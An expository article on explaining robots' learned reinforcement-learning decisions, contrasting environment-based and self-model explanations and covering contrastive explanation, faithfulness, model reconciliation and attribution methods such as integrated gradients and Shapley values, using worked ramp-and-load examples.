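# Explaining a Robot's Learned Decisions by Its Environment or by Its Model of Itself

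## What it means to explain a learned robot policy

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, grasp, fly and drive. The result is usually a neural network, a large array of numbers that turns sensor readings into motor commands without giving reasons for them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply those reasons, or to build systems whose reasons people can read directly. A robot's reason may lie in its surroundings (a wet ramp, a blocked door) or in what it has learned about itself (how far it reaches, how likely it is to succeed).

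### What the robot learns

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels across a yard to a loading dock, using either a short, direct ramp or a longer, level path. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the parcel's weight, the ramp's slope and whether the ramp is wet. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera image, wheel speeds and a tilt reading, and it usually contains less information than the state. An *action* is a command to the motors, simplified here to a choice between "ramp" and "detour". The *reward* is the score for each step, and the designers choose it. In this example, it is −1 for every second that passes, +100 for a delivery and −100 for a fall. The *transition function*, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the robot takes action a in state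 s. It describes the *dynamics*, including the effect of a wet ramp's slipperiness. The *policy*, π, is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions.

Textbooks often begin with the Markov decision process, the convenient case in which the robot observes the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, treats this as a special case of the partially observable problem, which most real robots face.

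Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, state the aim of training as the largest expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ that can make later rewards count for less. The quantity that matters most for explanation is the *action-value* Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If one knew these values for the best possible policy, Q*, choosing would be trivial:

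π*(s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a)

The policy picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second, gains 100 for arriving, and loses 100 if it falls instead, with later rewards counted in full. The ramp takes 20 seconds and the detour takes 60, and the robot never falls on the detour. On a dry ramp it falls 2 times in 100, so the ramp is worth −20 + 98 − 2 = 76 and the detour is worth −60 + 100 = 40. Rain raises the risk of a fall on the ramp to 30 in 100, which lowers the ramp's value to −20 + 70 − 30 = 20, so the robot takes the detour. The two routes have equal value when the risk of a fall on the ramp is 20 in 100, and above that risk the robot takes the detour.

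The robot does not start out with these numbers. Q-learning, one of the field's early breakthroughs, starts from a guess and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward r just received plus the best value available in the next state. The factor α sets how much of that difference each update corrects. A fall and a slow crossing both lower the value of the wet ramp, but the update combines their effects into a single number, which doesn't record how much each contributed.

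Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning that it never learns the transition function. Model-free policy optimisation doesn't learn it either, and adjusts the parameters of the policy directly. A *model-based* method may also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a world model as an internal simulator in which the robot can rehearse actions before taking them. Because such a model captures how things move and not what the designers want, it still works if they change the task, for example by doubling the penalty for a fall. Oh also warns that the literature uses the term inconsistently, sometimes for an explicit model of this kind and sometimes for any predictive structure inside a network.

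An explicit model is useful for explanation because one can run it on an action the robot never took and see whether it predicts that the robot would slide off the ramp. Gammelli and colleagues point out that some methods plan with the learned model, while others use it to speed up the training of a model-free policy. In the second case, the predicted fall may agree with the robot's decision even though the robot didn't use the model when making it.

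### Why the highest expected reward is no reason

According to the formula, the robot took the detour because the detour had the highest expected reward. The same reason would have applied to the opposite choice the day before, when the ramp was dry and the robot drove up it. Because this reason applies to every action an optimal policy takes, it cannot explain why the robot chose this one. Sakai and Nagai (2021) make this criticism in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* of research that only makes policies transparent. They write that such work reveals which action goes with which state, but that the agent "can only explain that an action should maximize the cumulative reward".

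For a learned policy, the sentence may not even be true. Training produces estimates, which can be wrong, so the most anyone can say for certain is that the network gave the action the highest score.

Showing people the numbers would probably not help much. "Forty against twenty" gives the margin but leaves out the rain. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to convey rewards and costs numerically proved overwhelming and unintuitive for complex policies. A person in the yard wants to know that the ramp lost 56 points overnight, entirely because of the risk of a fall.

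### Why this and not that

That last fact is useful because it compares two cases. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the philosophy and psychology of explanation and found broad support for the idea that explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why P happened instead of some alternative Q, which Miller calls the foil. They often leave the foil unsaid, but the right answer depends on it, even for the same action. The answer to "Why the detour rather than the ramp?" is about rain, while the answer to "Why the detour rather than waiting for the ramp to dry?" is about the penalty on lost seconds.

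A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (Miller and colleagues, 2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that an explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can ignore every cause they share. The battery, the motors and the map of the yard all contributed to the detour, but the explanation can omit them because they would have contributed just as much to taking the ramp.

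*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes an objection to this theory from the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that older theories could account for them even if they were. The objection seems less important in robotics than in philosophy, because a method that can answer "why this and not that?" is useful whether or not every question takes that form.

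A more practical worry is that people may rarely ask robots such questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and only 28% of those named an alternative. Participants also gave why-questions the second-lowest average importance of the twelve categories. They gave the highest to questions about potential trouble, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something.

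The small share of why-questions in the dataset is awkward for a field built around "why", but less so than it looks. Questions like "how did you decide?" are counted separately and add another 5.4%. Most of the videos showed robots succeeding, whereas people tend to ask why when something surprises them. Answering a contrastive why-question also requires finding out what the policy would do in a changed situation, which is what a what-if question asks.

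Whether an explanation works also depends on what the listener believes. In an example from Sakai and Nagai, a user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. A good explanation is that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, but this works only if the user believes there is still a drink in the refrigerator. Sakai and Nagai formalize this idea with a definition from research on automated planning. Let M be the robot's estimate of how the user pictures the task, and suppose that planning from M leads to a policy other than the robot's own policy π. An explanation is then a piece of information ε such that planning from M + ε leads to π. Giving the user π itself does not count, because the user would learn what the robot does but not why. The robot also needs a decent estimate of M, since it cannot otherwise tell which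 ε is missing.

### Reading a policy or explaining it afterwards

Some policies are intrinsically interpretable, meaning that a person can read them without a separate explanation. Examples include the rule "If the ramp is steep and wet, take the detour", a small decision tree, and a short equation. A policy that people can't read needs a *post-hoc* explanation, produced after training.

A surrogate falls between the two, as a readable model that researchers train to imitate the unreadable one. A surrogate decision tree is easy to follow, but strictly speaking it explains only its own decisions, which may differ from those of the network that controls the robot.

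*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) is the fullest recent account of how researchers have divided their efforts. Published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, it covers more than 250 papers, but its selection stops at 2024 and so omits the newest work on robots. It lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a readable surrogate.

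Explanations also differ in what they explain. "Why did the robot take the detour this morning?" is about one action, while "When does it take detours?" is about the whole policy. An explanation of one detour may not help predict later ones, and an explanation of the whole policy may be too coarse to account for this morning's. Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions, and suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier gives one output at a time, so it has no sequences to explain.

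Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that scoring the inputs to a policy network can show which of them influenced an action without showing how the action serves the long-term goal. Suppose a robot heading for its dock drives away from it. A wet patch on the ramp may well have influenced the decision, but the move still looks absurd until one knows that the path bends back towards the dock.

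It is hard to say how good most of these methods are. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 include a user study of their method, and only 55 compare it with another explainability method. Researchers also disagree on how to classify explanations.

### Clear and false

An explanation has to be both plausible and faithful, two demands that are easily confused. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A printout of every number in the network would be faithful but useless, while a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning is more dangerous.

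Suppose that during the delivery robot's training it rained mostly on dark afternoons, when the yard lamps were on. The network could then have learned to respond to the glare of the lamps instead of the water. One dry evening the lamps come on, the robot takes the detour, and a text module reports, "I avoided the ramp because wet ramps are slippery." This explanation is false, although a careful driver might say the same thing. Anyone who believes it will expect the robot to avoid a wet ramp at noon, when the lamps are off, but the robot may take the ramp and drop the parcel.

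The text module in this story is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators that learn from explanations written by people, and note that such training doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Saulières describes two works in reinforcement learning that use this method, in which Ehsan and colleagues gather human explanations for pairs of states and actions and train a model to produce more. A model trained this way learns what people would say about a situation, which may differ from the policy's reason for acting.

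Large language models make the problem more pressing because they write so well. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may make up its answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) finds the same weakness when language models explain their own answers. Their written reasoning often reads like a logical derivation but can omit factors that affected the result. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge the faithfulness of explanations through indirect measures, each with its own assumptions.

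### Why robots are harder than games

In many video games the player has only a few buttons, so the foil for any move is one of the other buttons. A robot's actions are usually continuous, and its policy may operate at the level of individual wheel speeds. Few people would ask why a wheel turned at 3.1 revolutions per second rather than 3.2, so someone has to group the commands into units such as "took the detour" before people can ask sensible questions about them.

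Gammelli and colleagues describe a typical drone in which a planner runs about 10 times a second, a flight controller runs around 200 times a second, and motion sensors report up to 1,000 times a second. At 200 commands a second, a one-minute detour contains 12,000 commands to group. The drone may update its three-dimensional map only twice a second, so a sudden swerve can be based on a map that is half a second out of date.

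Sensors are also noisy. If fresh paint makes a dry ramp look wet, "the ramp was wet" is false, and the faithful explanation is that the ramp looked wet in the camera image. Saulières notes that most methods for scoring the inputs behind an action use saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image and work only when the state is an image. These maps suit many video games, but they help little with a robot that also acts on non-image readings such as joint angles and motor torques.

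A robot's body can also make its decisions hard to understand. Sakai and Nagai observe that people seldom need to ask one another what they are doing, because they share a body type and much background knowledge, neither of which they share with a robot. Baier and colleagues include failures caused by a robot's physical limitations among the things it may need to explain. A person who easily steps over a low kerb will be puzzled when a small-wheeled robot turns back there. A fuller description of the yard will not help, because the person has seen the kerb and is wrong only about what the robot can do.

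## Environment and self as two sources of reasons

Someone who doesn't know it has rained and someone who overestimates what the robot's wheels can do will both find its decision strange, but they need different facts to understand it. We can separate these facts by writing the state as a pair, s = (e, b), where e describes the surroundings, such as water on a ramp, and b describes the robot's body, including its joint angles, battery charge and the weight on its back. The policy chooses an action a = π(e, b).

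An *environment-based explanation* names a change in the environment, from e to e′, that would have altered the action with the body b unchanged, so that π(e′, b) differs from π(e, b). Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, produce such explanations by predicting what the world should have been like for the agent to prefer another action.

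A *self-model explanation* names a change that would have altered the action, either in b or in a prediction q that the robot makes about itself, such as how far it will slide or how likely it is to arrive. The prediction counts as a reason only if the policy uses it, so that a = π(e, b, q) and a different q could have produced a different action.

Predictions of this sort combine facts about the environment and the self. The chance of slipping depends on both the water and the feet, so "the robot expected to slip" is a self-model explanation that also involves the ramp. Both this explanation and "the ramp was wet" can be true of the same decision, because the water raised the expected slip, which lowered the speed.

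Both definitions rely on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the situation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places counterfactual questions on the top rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. With a trained policy, it is easy to feed the network a changed input and read off the new action, but harder to know whether that input describes a situation that could occur. A dry-looking ramp may never occur together with the joint readings of a slipping robot, so the network's response to that combination may mean little.

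Engineers have built the division between robot and surroundings into working machines. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, studied robot arms that push objects around a table while a camera watches. They masked the arm out of the camera image and split the prediction of what happens next into two factors:

P(r′, w′ | r, w, a) = P_r(r′ | r, a) · P_w(w′ | w, r, r′, a)

Here r is the state of the arm, w is the image of everything else, and a prime marks the next moment. The first factor predicts the arm's motion, and the second predicts what that motion does to the objects. Hu and colleagues trained the model on a cheap arm with five degrees of freedom, then replaced the first factor with one for a very different arm with seven. The new arm could push objects without further training.

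The first factor contains no w, so the arm goes where its motors move it regardless of what is on the table. This assumption is reasonable for an arm on a fixed base pushing light objects. It fails for a legged robot on a wet ramp, whose legs move differently when the ground gives way. One can still describe the ramp and the robot separately, but predicting the robot's motion requires information about the ramp.

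### One ramp, four speeds

Suppose a four-legged robot climbs a ramp, sometimes with a load on its back, and its policy commands these speeds:

| | Unloaded | Loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ramp | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Wet ramp | 0.4 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

On a wet day, the loaded robot climbs the ramp at 0.3 m/s. The environment-based explanation is that it would have commanded 0.7 m/s on a dry ramp. The self-model explanation is that it would have commanded 0.4 m/s if it had registered no load. Both are true, and which one answers a person's question depends on the alternative they have in mind.

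If someone asks why the robot isn't doing at least 0.5, only the water explains it, because removing the load would raise the speed to just 0.4. If they ask why it isn't doing at least 0.4, either the water or the load is enough of an explanation. If they remember the robot trotting up at 1.0 and ask why it doesn't now, a complete answer must include both, because neither change alone would restore that speed.

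The two effects don't add. Starting from 1.0 m/s, water alone lowers the commanded speed by 0.6 m/s and the load alone lowers it by 0.3 m/s. Adding these reductions would give 0.1 m/s for a loaded robot on a wet ramp, but the policy commands 0.3 m/s. The load therefore lowers the speed by only 0.1 m/s on a wet ramp, compared with 0.3 m/s on a dry one. A plausible reason is that slowing down for the water also removes much of the danger from the load.

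In this example the effects are closer to multiplying than adding. Water leaves the robot with 40% of its speed and the load leaves it with 70%, and 70% of 0.4 is 0.28. But a neural network need not follow either rule, so the only safe way to find the joint effect is to query the policy in all four situations. Even then, the table doesn't show how much of the total loss of 0.7 m/s is due to the water. Dividing the loss between the water and the load requires a further rule, which attribution methods supply.

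### When the robot is wrong about its body

So far the policy has been a function of the robot's true surroundings and true body. A real policy has only sensor readings and what can be inferred from them, so a = π(ê, b̂) is more accurate, where ê and b̂ are estimates of the surroundings and the body.

Suppose someone removes the robot's load while it is on a dry ramp, but the robot's estimate of its own weight doesn't change. The robot keeps commanding 0.7 m/s, although it could go 1.0 m/s. It is slow because its body model still includes a load, not because it is carrying one. One can check this by changing the real load while holding the estimate fixed, which doesn't affect the command, and then correcting the estimate, which raises the command to 1.0 m/s. A wrong self-model can therefore be the true reason for an action. A self-model explanation has to cite the robot's model of its body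 because a change in the body alters the decision only if it changes the estimate.

Rapid Motor Adaptation shows that an estimate can be loosely connected to the robot's body. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in simulation for the four-legged A1 robot. Besides the robot's joint readings, the policy receives eight numbers that summarise conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. In simulation, one network computes these numbers from the true conditions. Nobody knows the true conditions on a real hillside, so a second network estimates the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. This works because a leg rarely moves exactly as commanded, and the size and direction of the error depend on the conditions.

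Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers only have to lead to the right action, not describe the true conditions, and that different conditions can have identical effects on everything the robot senses. For example, a heavy load and weak motors might produce much the same sensor readings. In simulated tests, the method succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% achieved by a policy that received the eight numbers computed from the true conditions. When a network instead estimated the physical quantities, success fell to 56.5%.

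The version that estimated its own mass and motor strength would have been easier to explain, but it walked worse. For the version that walked better, an explanation such as "the robot slowed down because it was carrying five kilograms" may separate load from motor strength when the policy does not.

### Three things called a self-model

The word "self-model" covers at least three things, and a robot can have any one of them without the others.

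A *model of the body* predicts how the body moves when the motors turn. It can predict where a foot will land without information about the robot's destination. Robots can learn such models from their own movements. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) uses the psychologist Ulric Neisser's list of five selves (ecological, interpersonal, extended, private and conceptual) and places the body schema at the lowest level, the ecological or sensorimotor self.

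A *prediction of one's own future behaviour* covers what the policy will choose and what will happen as a result. A body model can't supply this. It can predict how the legs will swing at 0.3 m/s, but not that the policy will command that speed. The best-known tests of such predictions use language models. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes experiments that trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The results suggest that some models can draw on information about themselves that an observer of their behaviour lacks.

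A *report on one's own internal state*, or self-report, is a statement such as "my estimate of the ramp's grip is low". *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. By this standard, the sentence about grip is introspective if the estimate produced it, but not if a text module inferred the low estimate from the robot slowing down, even if the inference is correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the similar case of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings.

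It is unclear how far language models meet this standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one negative result it cites, Song and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. These studies tested language models, not robot policies, so they provide little evidence about how well a robot would do.

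These explanations can be wrong about different things. "At this weight its feet slide on wet metal" is a claim about the body. "At 0.7 m/s it would probably have fallen" is a claim about future behaviour, and it can be wrong even if the body model is perfect, for instance if the policy would have braked in time. "Its estimate of grip was low" is a claim about the estimate, so it can be true even if the grip was excellent.

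### Bringing the user's picture into line

For Sakai and Nagai, an explanation supplies the information ε missing from M, the robot's estimate of how the user pictures the task. That picture is a decision problem, made up of the available actions, the possible states and a transition function that also gives the cost of each step. The robot has its own version, M_R. A planning algorithm takes a decision problem and a constraint τ, such as "find the cheapest plan", and returns a policy:

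plan(M_R, τ_R) = π

The robot needs to explain itself when plan(M, τ_U) differs from π, where τ_U is the constraint it attributes to the user. Sakai and Nagai note several ways to close this gap, such as having the robot change its own constraint and behave more predictably, but they concentrate on repairing the user's decision problem.

Planning researchers call this *model reconciliation*. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier planning systems justified each plan by a model that the user didn't share. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the user's model that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in that model too.

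In the ramp example, a user who knows about the load but not the water expects 0.7 m/s, so the explanation ε is "the ramp is wet". A user who knows about the water but not the load expects 0.4 m/s, so ε is "there is a load". The decision is the same in both cases, but what the user doesn't know determines whether the explanation is about the robot's surroundings or its body.

A user who knows neither fact expects a speed of 1.0 and needs to be told both. If there is time to mention only one, the water is the better choice because mentioning it lowers the expected speed to 0.4, while mentioning the load lowers it only to 0.7. Persiani and Hellström formalise this kind of choice in *The Mirror Agent Model*. They measure the distance between the agent's model and the observer's model of the agent, and select the message that reduces it most. In their user study, participants guessed a robot's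 intention much sooner when it announced its most informative planned actions first than when it announced its planned actions in forward or reverse order. Another option is to choose the smallest sufficient update, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several, and that users value them differently even when they are theoretically equivalent.

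Model reconciliation has trouble with policies that have learned a mistaken association. The delivery robot described earlier takes the detour whenever the yard lamps are on. "With the lamps off, it would have taken the ramp" is a good environment-based explanation because it identifies a change that alters the action. But no fact about the yard would make a sensible planner take a detour because of a lamp. To reconcile the models, the user would have to learn that the robot treats lamplight as water, and the robot's model of itself is unlikely to include this.

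Sakai and Nagai also begin by assuming that user and robot can perform the same task, with "no difference in physical or computational abilities". This is a large assumption when separating environment from self, because it removes the misunderstandings that come from not knowing what the robot's body can do. If I had the robot's body, I could predict its speed by imagining myself on the ramp, and any mistake would come from something I didn't know about the situation or the goal.

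The person puzzled by the small-wheeled robot at the kerb had one of those misunderstandings. On the ramp, a user who knows about the water and the load might still expect 0.8 m/s because they could carry the same load up at an easy walk. This user needs to learn how easily the robot's feet slide. The assumption also rules out differences in planning ability, so it doesn't cover users who have all the facts but can't plan as far ahead as the robot.

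To handle unequal abilities, Sakai and Nagai propose replacing the policy the user would follow with the policy the user expects of the robot. This leaves the equations unchanged, though Sakai and Nagai concede that the expectation is harder to estimate. The change seems right, but it puts the slippery feet and the wet ramp into the same transition function without distinguishing them. For future research, they call for a world model that separates the robot's internal state, the other party's internal state and the external world.

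### How others divide the field

Researchers have mostly classified explanation methods by distinctions other than environment versus self. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort 49 papers by the part of the learning problem they explain, in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. *Feature importance* explanations cover the immediate context of a single action. *Learning process and MDP* (Markov decision process) explanations cover past experience and components of the problem such as its dynamics and rewards. *Policy-level* explanations describe long-term behaviour.

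Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, start from the psychology of how people explain behaviour. Their framework traces an outcome back through the agent's action, goal and disposition to what it perceived, and allows for uncontrolled events such as a slipping wheel. Since most learning agents have one fixed goal, they also give a simpler version with only perception, action and outcome, and they review existing methods by perception and action. Saulières asks first what a method explains (the whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action) and then how.

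Dazeley and colleagues also discuss attribution theory, the closest human parallel to the split between environment and self. The theory, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, distinguishes *situational* causes, such as accidents and external events, from *dispositional* ones, such as personality, motives and beliefs. The parallel is imperfect because a heavy load on a robot's back is not a motive or a belief, and most people would call it part of the situation.

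In the ramp example, all three schemes put "On a dry ramp it would have commanded 0.7" and "without the load it would have commanded 0.4" in the same category, because each describes how a single action would have changed if one input had been different. None of the schemes distinguishes the first input, which describes the world, from the second, which describes the robot.

Elsewhere, the schemes deliberately group self and environment together. Under explanations that draw on a model of the problem, Milani and colleagues include a generative model of the environment, used to answer what-if questions. They also include work by Cruz and colleagues that justifies an action by forecasting the robot's own chance of success, such as 85% against 38% for the alternative.

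Saulières states that the field has no agreed taxonomy, and gives the schemes of Milani and Dazeley as examples of the disagreement. The split between environment and self sorts explanations by what they refer to, so it is compatible with any of these schemes. The same scoring method can produce either kind of explanation, depending on whether the highest score goes to a patch of the camera image or to a joint torque.

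### Where the body ends

In reinforcement learning, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The environment therefore usually includes parts of the robot's own body, such as its motors, mechanical linkages and sensors. The chapter describes a robot that collects empty cans and decides what to do based only on whether its battery charge is high or low. In the notation used above, that robot's state contains only b and no e, although the textbook counts the battery as part of the environment.

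The chapter also notes that the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes. It gives the example of a driver, whose actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces at the tyres, or choices of destination. In an exercise, the reader considers whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

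*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment generally changes the optimal action-values. For many algorithms, though, moving it doesn't change the behaviour once the engineers have fixed how the network represents those values. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a chosen frame of reference. Two people can therefore agree on everything a robot does and still disagree about whether a reason lies in the robot or outside it.

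Kumar and colleagues labelled 17 quantities the "environment" of their walking robot. Two were friction and the height of the ground. Of the other 15, three described the mass on the robot and its position, and twelve described the strength of its motors. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a later survey, keeps the label. By contrast, in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), the robot learns a self-model that implicitly includes friction along with the robot's mass distribution, geometry and actuation.

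Friction can be assigned to either the environment or the robot, because it depends on both the floor and the foot. Kumar and colleagues changed both when they tested their robot on a slippery surface, pouring oil on a plastic sheet and wrapping the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed in 90% of runs, and in the run they plotted, its estimates shifted as it began to slip. The robot sensed only its own movements, so it may have had no way to tell whether it was adapting to the oil or to its wrapped feet. A better explanation would name the oil and the plastic instead of "friction", putting the oil in e and the plastic on the feet in b.

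A parcel on the ground is part of the robot's surroundings. On the robot's back, it moves with the robot and changes how the robot moves, so it counts as part of the body in the ramp example. Someone deciding whether to take the parcel off may still think of it as a separate object. "The parcel is too heavy" and "the motors are too weak for the parcel" describe the same mismatch, but the first is more useful to a person who can repack the parcel, and the second to a person who can order a stronger robot. An explanation should not switch between them halfway through, because it would then count the same cause twice.

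Suppose a robot picks up a stick and can now reach a high shelf. *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously* (Martin, 2022) argues that agents can transform their bodies by taking tools into their decision making, as crows do with twigs. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) likewise suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent's control and understanding grow. One can look for this shift in the robot's models. If the model that predicts the robot's reach now includes the stick, then "it can reach the shelf" is a self-model explanation. If the robot still tracks the stick as a separate object in its gripper, the stick is part of the environment.

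Some tools are easier than others to count as part of the robot's body. Martin points out that the body enters reinforcement learning through the dynamics, which depend on properties such as mass and material, and through the streams of sensor readings and motor commands. A stick changes only the dynamics, while a powered screwdriver that the robot can switch on also adds a motor command and a torque reading.

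## Scoring which sensor readings drove an action

An attribution method scores how much each input to a policy contributed to an action. A robot's inputs come from *proprioception*, which senses its own body through readings such as joint angles and motor torques, and *exteroception*, which senses its surroundings through cameras and terrain scans. Engineers know which sensor each input comes from, so they can easily tell whether the highest-scoring inputs are readings of the body or of the surroundings. This is not a fully reliable way to tell which of the two drove the action, because body readings can also reflect the surroundings. For example, the torque at a knee depends on the ground as well as on the leg.

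### Gradients

The simplest score is the size of the gradient:

|∂π/∂x_i|

The gradient of the action with respect to an input x_i is how much the action changes per unit change in x_i while the other inputs stay fixed. Researchers call it *saliency*. A computer can find the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, so it can quickly score every pixel, even in an image with thousands of them. People usually view these scores as a heat map.

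Saliency measures the effect of tiny changes in a reading, but a decision may depend on a large change. Suppose a wetness sensor reads 0 on a dry ramp and 1 on a soaked one. As the reading rises from 0 to 0.3, the policy lowers the unloaded robot's speed from 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s, then holds it there for higher readings. On a soaked ramp, a little more or less water doesn't change the speed, so the gradient is zero. Saliency therefore scores the water at zero, even though the water alone caused a slowdown of 0.6 m/s. Saliency also depends on units, so the same joint angle scores about 57 times higher in radians than in degrees.

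*Integrated gradients* avoid both problems. One chooses a baseline input x̂, such as the readings on a dry ramp, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x̂_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂π/∂x_i (x̂ + t(x − x̂)) dt

The line from dry to soaked crosses the range where the speed falls, so the water's score is the full −0.6. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the action at x and the action at the baseline. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the baseline.

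### Dividing the slowdown

The water alone would slow the robot on the ramp by 0.6 m/s and the load alone by 0.3, but together they slow it by 0.7. The two effects overlap by 0.2, so dividing the 0.7 between them requires a rule for the overlap.

The most popular rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together. His answer was to let the members join one at a time, record how much each one adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For a policy, the members are the inputs:

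φ_i = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the set of all n inputs, C is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(C) is the action when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of C come before i.

On the ramp there are only two orders. Let v(∅) = 1.0, v(water) = 0.4, v(load) = 0.7 and v(water, load) = 0.3. Then:

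φ_water = ½ (0.4 − 1.0) + ½ (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.5

φ_load = ½ (0.7 − 1.0) + ½ (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.2

The water accounts for −0.5 m/s and the load for −0.2 m/s, which add up to the observed −0.7 m/s. Each figure includes half of the overlap.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the whole difference (*efficiency*). Inputs that add the same amount to every group must get the same score (*symmetry*), and an input that never adds anything must get zero (*nullity*). Combining two games must combine their scores in the same proportions (*linearity*). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example with a surprising result, a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties have a majority, so each party scores one third, even the one with 2 members.

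The wet ramp slows the loaded robot by 0.4 and the unloaded robot by 0.6. The Shapley value of −0.5 is the average of these two effects, so drying the ramp would not raise the robot's speed by exactly 0.5 in either case. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a total, but running the policy with a dry-ramp reading is the direct way to find out what would happen on a dry ramp.

### What it means to remove a reading

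A policy network needs a number for every input, so one can't leave an input out. In the calculation above, removing the water meant making the ramp dry, and removing the load meant taking it off the robot's back. Most sensors have no reading that naturally means "absent"; a joint angle of zero, for example, is just another posture. *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to build readable copies of trained policies, warns that naively masking inputs can create states that never occurred in training and make the scores unreliable.

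The usual alternative is to fill in the missing readings from a log of the robot's past experience and average the results. Suppose that customers order heavy goods only on rainy days, so half the climbs in the log are dry and unloaded and the other half are wet and loaded. The average commanded speed is then 0.65 m/s. *Marginal* removal draws the missing readings from the whole log, whether or not they fit the known ones. If only the wet ramp is known, it averages the speeds with and without a load, which gives 0.35. *Conditional* removal draws only from climbs that match what is known. Every wet climb in the log was loaded, so it gives 0.3. The same action then has three different explanations:

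| Meaning of "removed" | Starting speed | Water | Load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp dry, load taken off | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Marginal | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Conditional | 0.65 | −0.175 | −0.175 | −0.35 |

Marginal removal gives the water a score two and a half times as high as the load's, while conditional removal gives them equal scores because in this log either fact can be inferred from the other.

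Researchers have argued about this choice for years. Marginal removal runs the policy on a loaded robot on a dry ramp, a combination that never appears in the log. With real sensors it can produce physically impossible combinations, such as leg angles that put a foot below the floor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that a model's outputs on such inputs may be irrelevant to the case being explained, yet still affect the explanation. The paper cites an experiment by Slack and colleagues on KernelSHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

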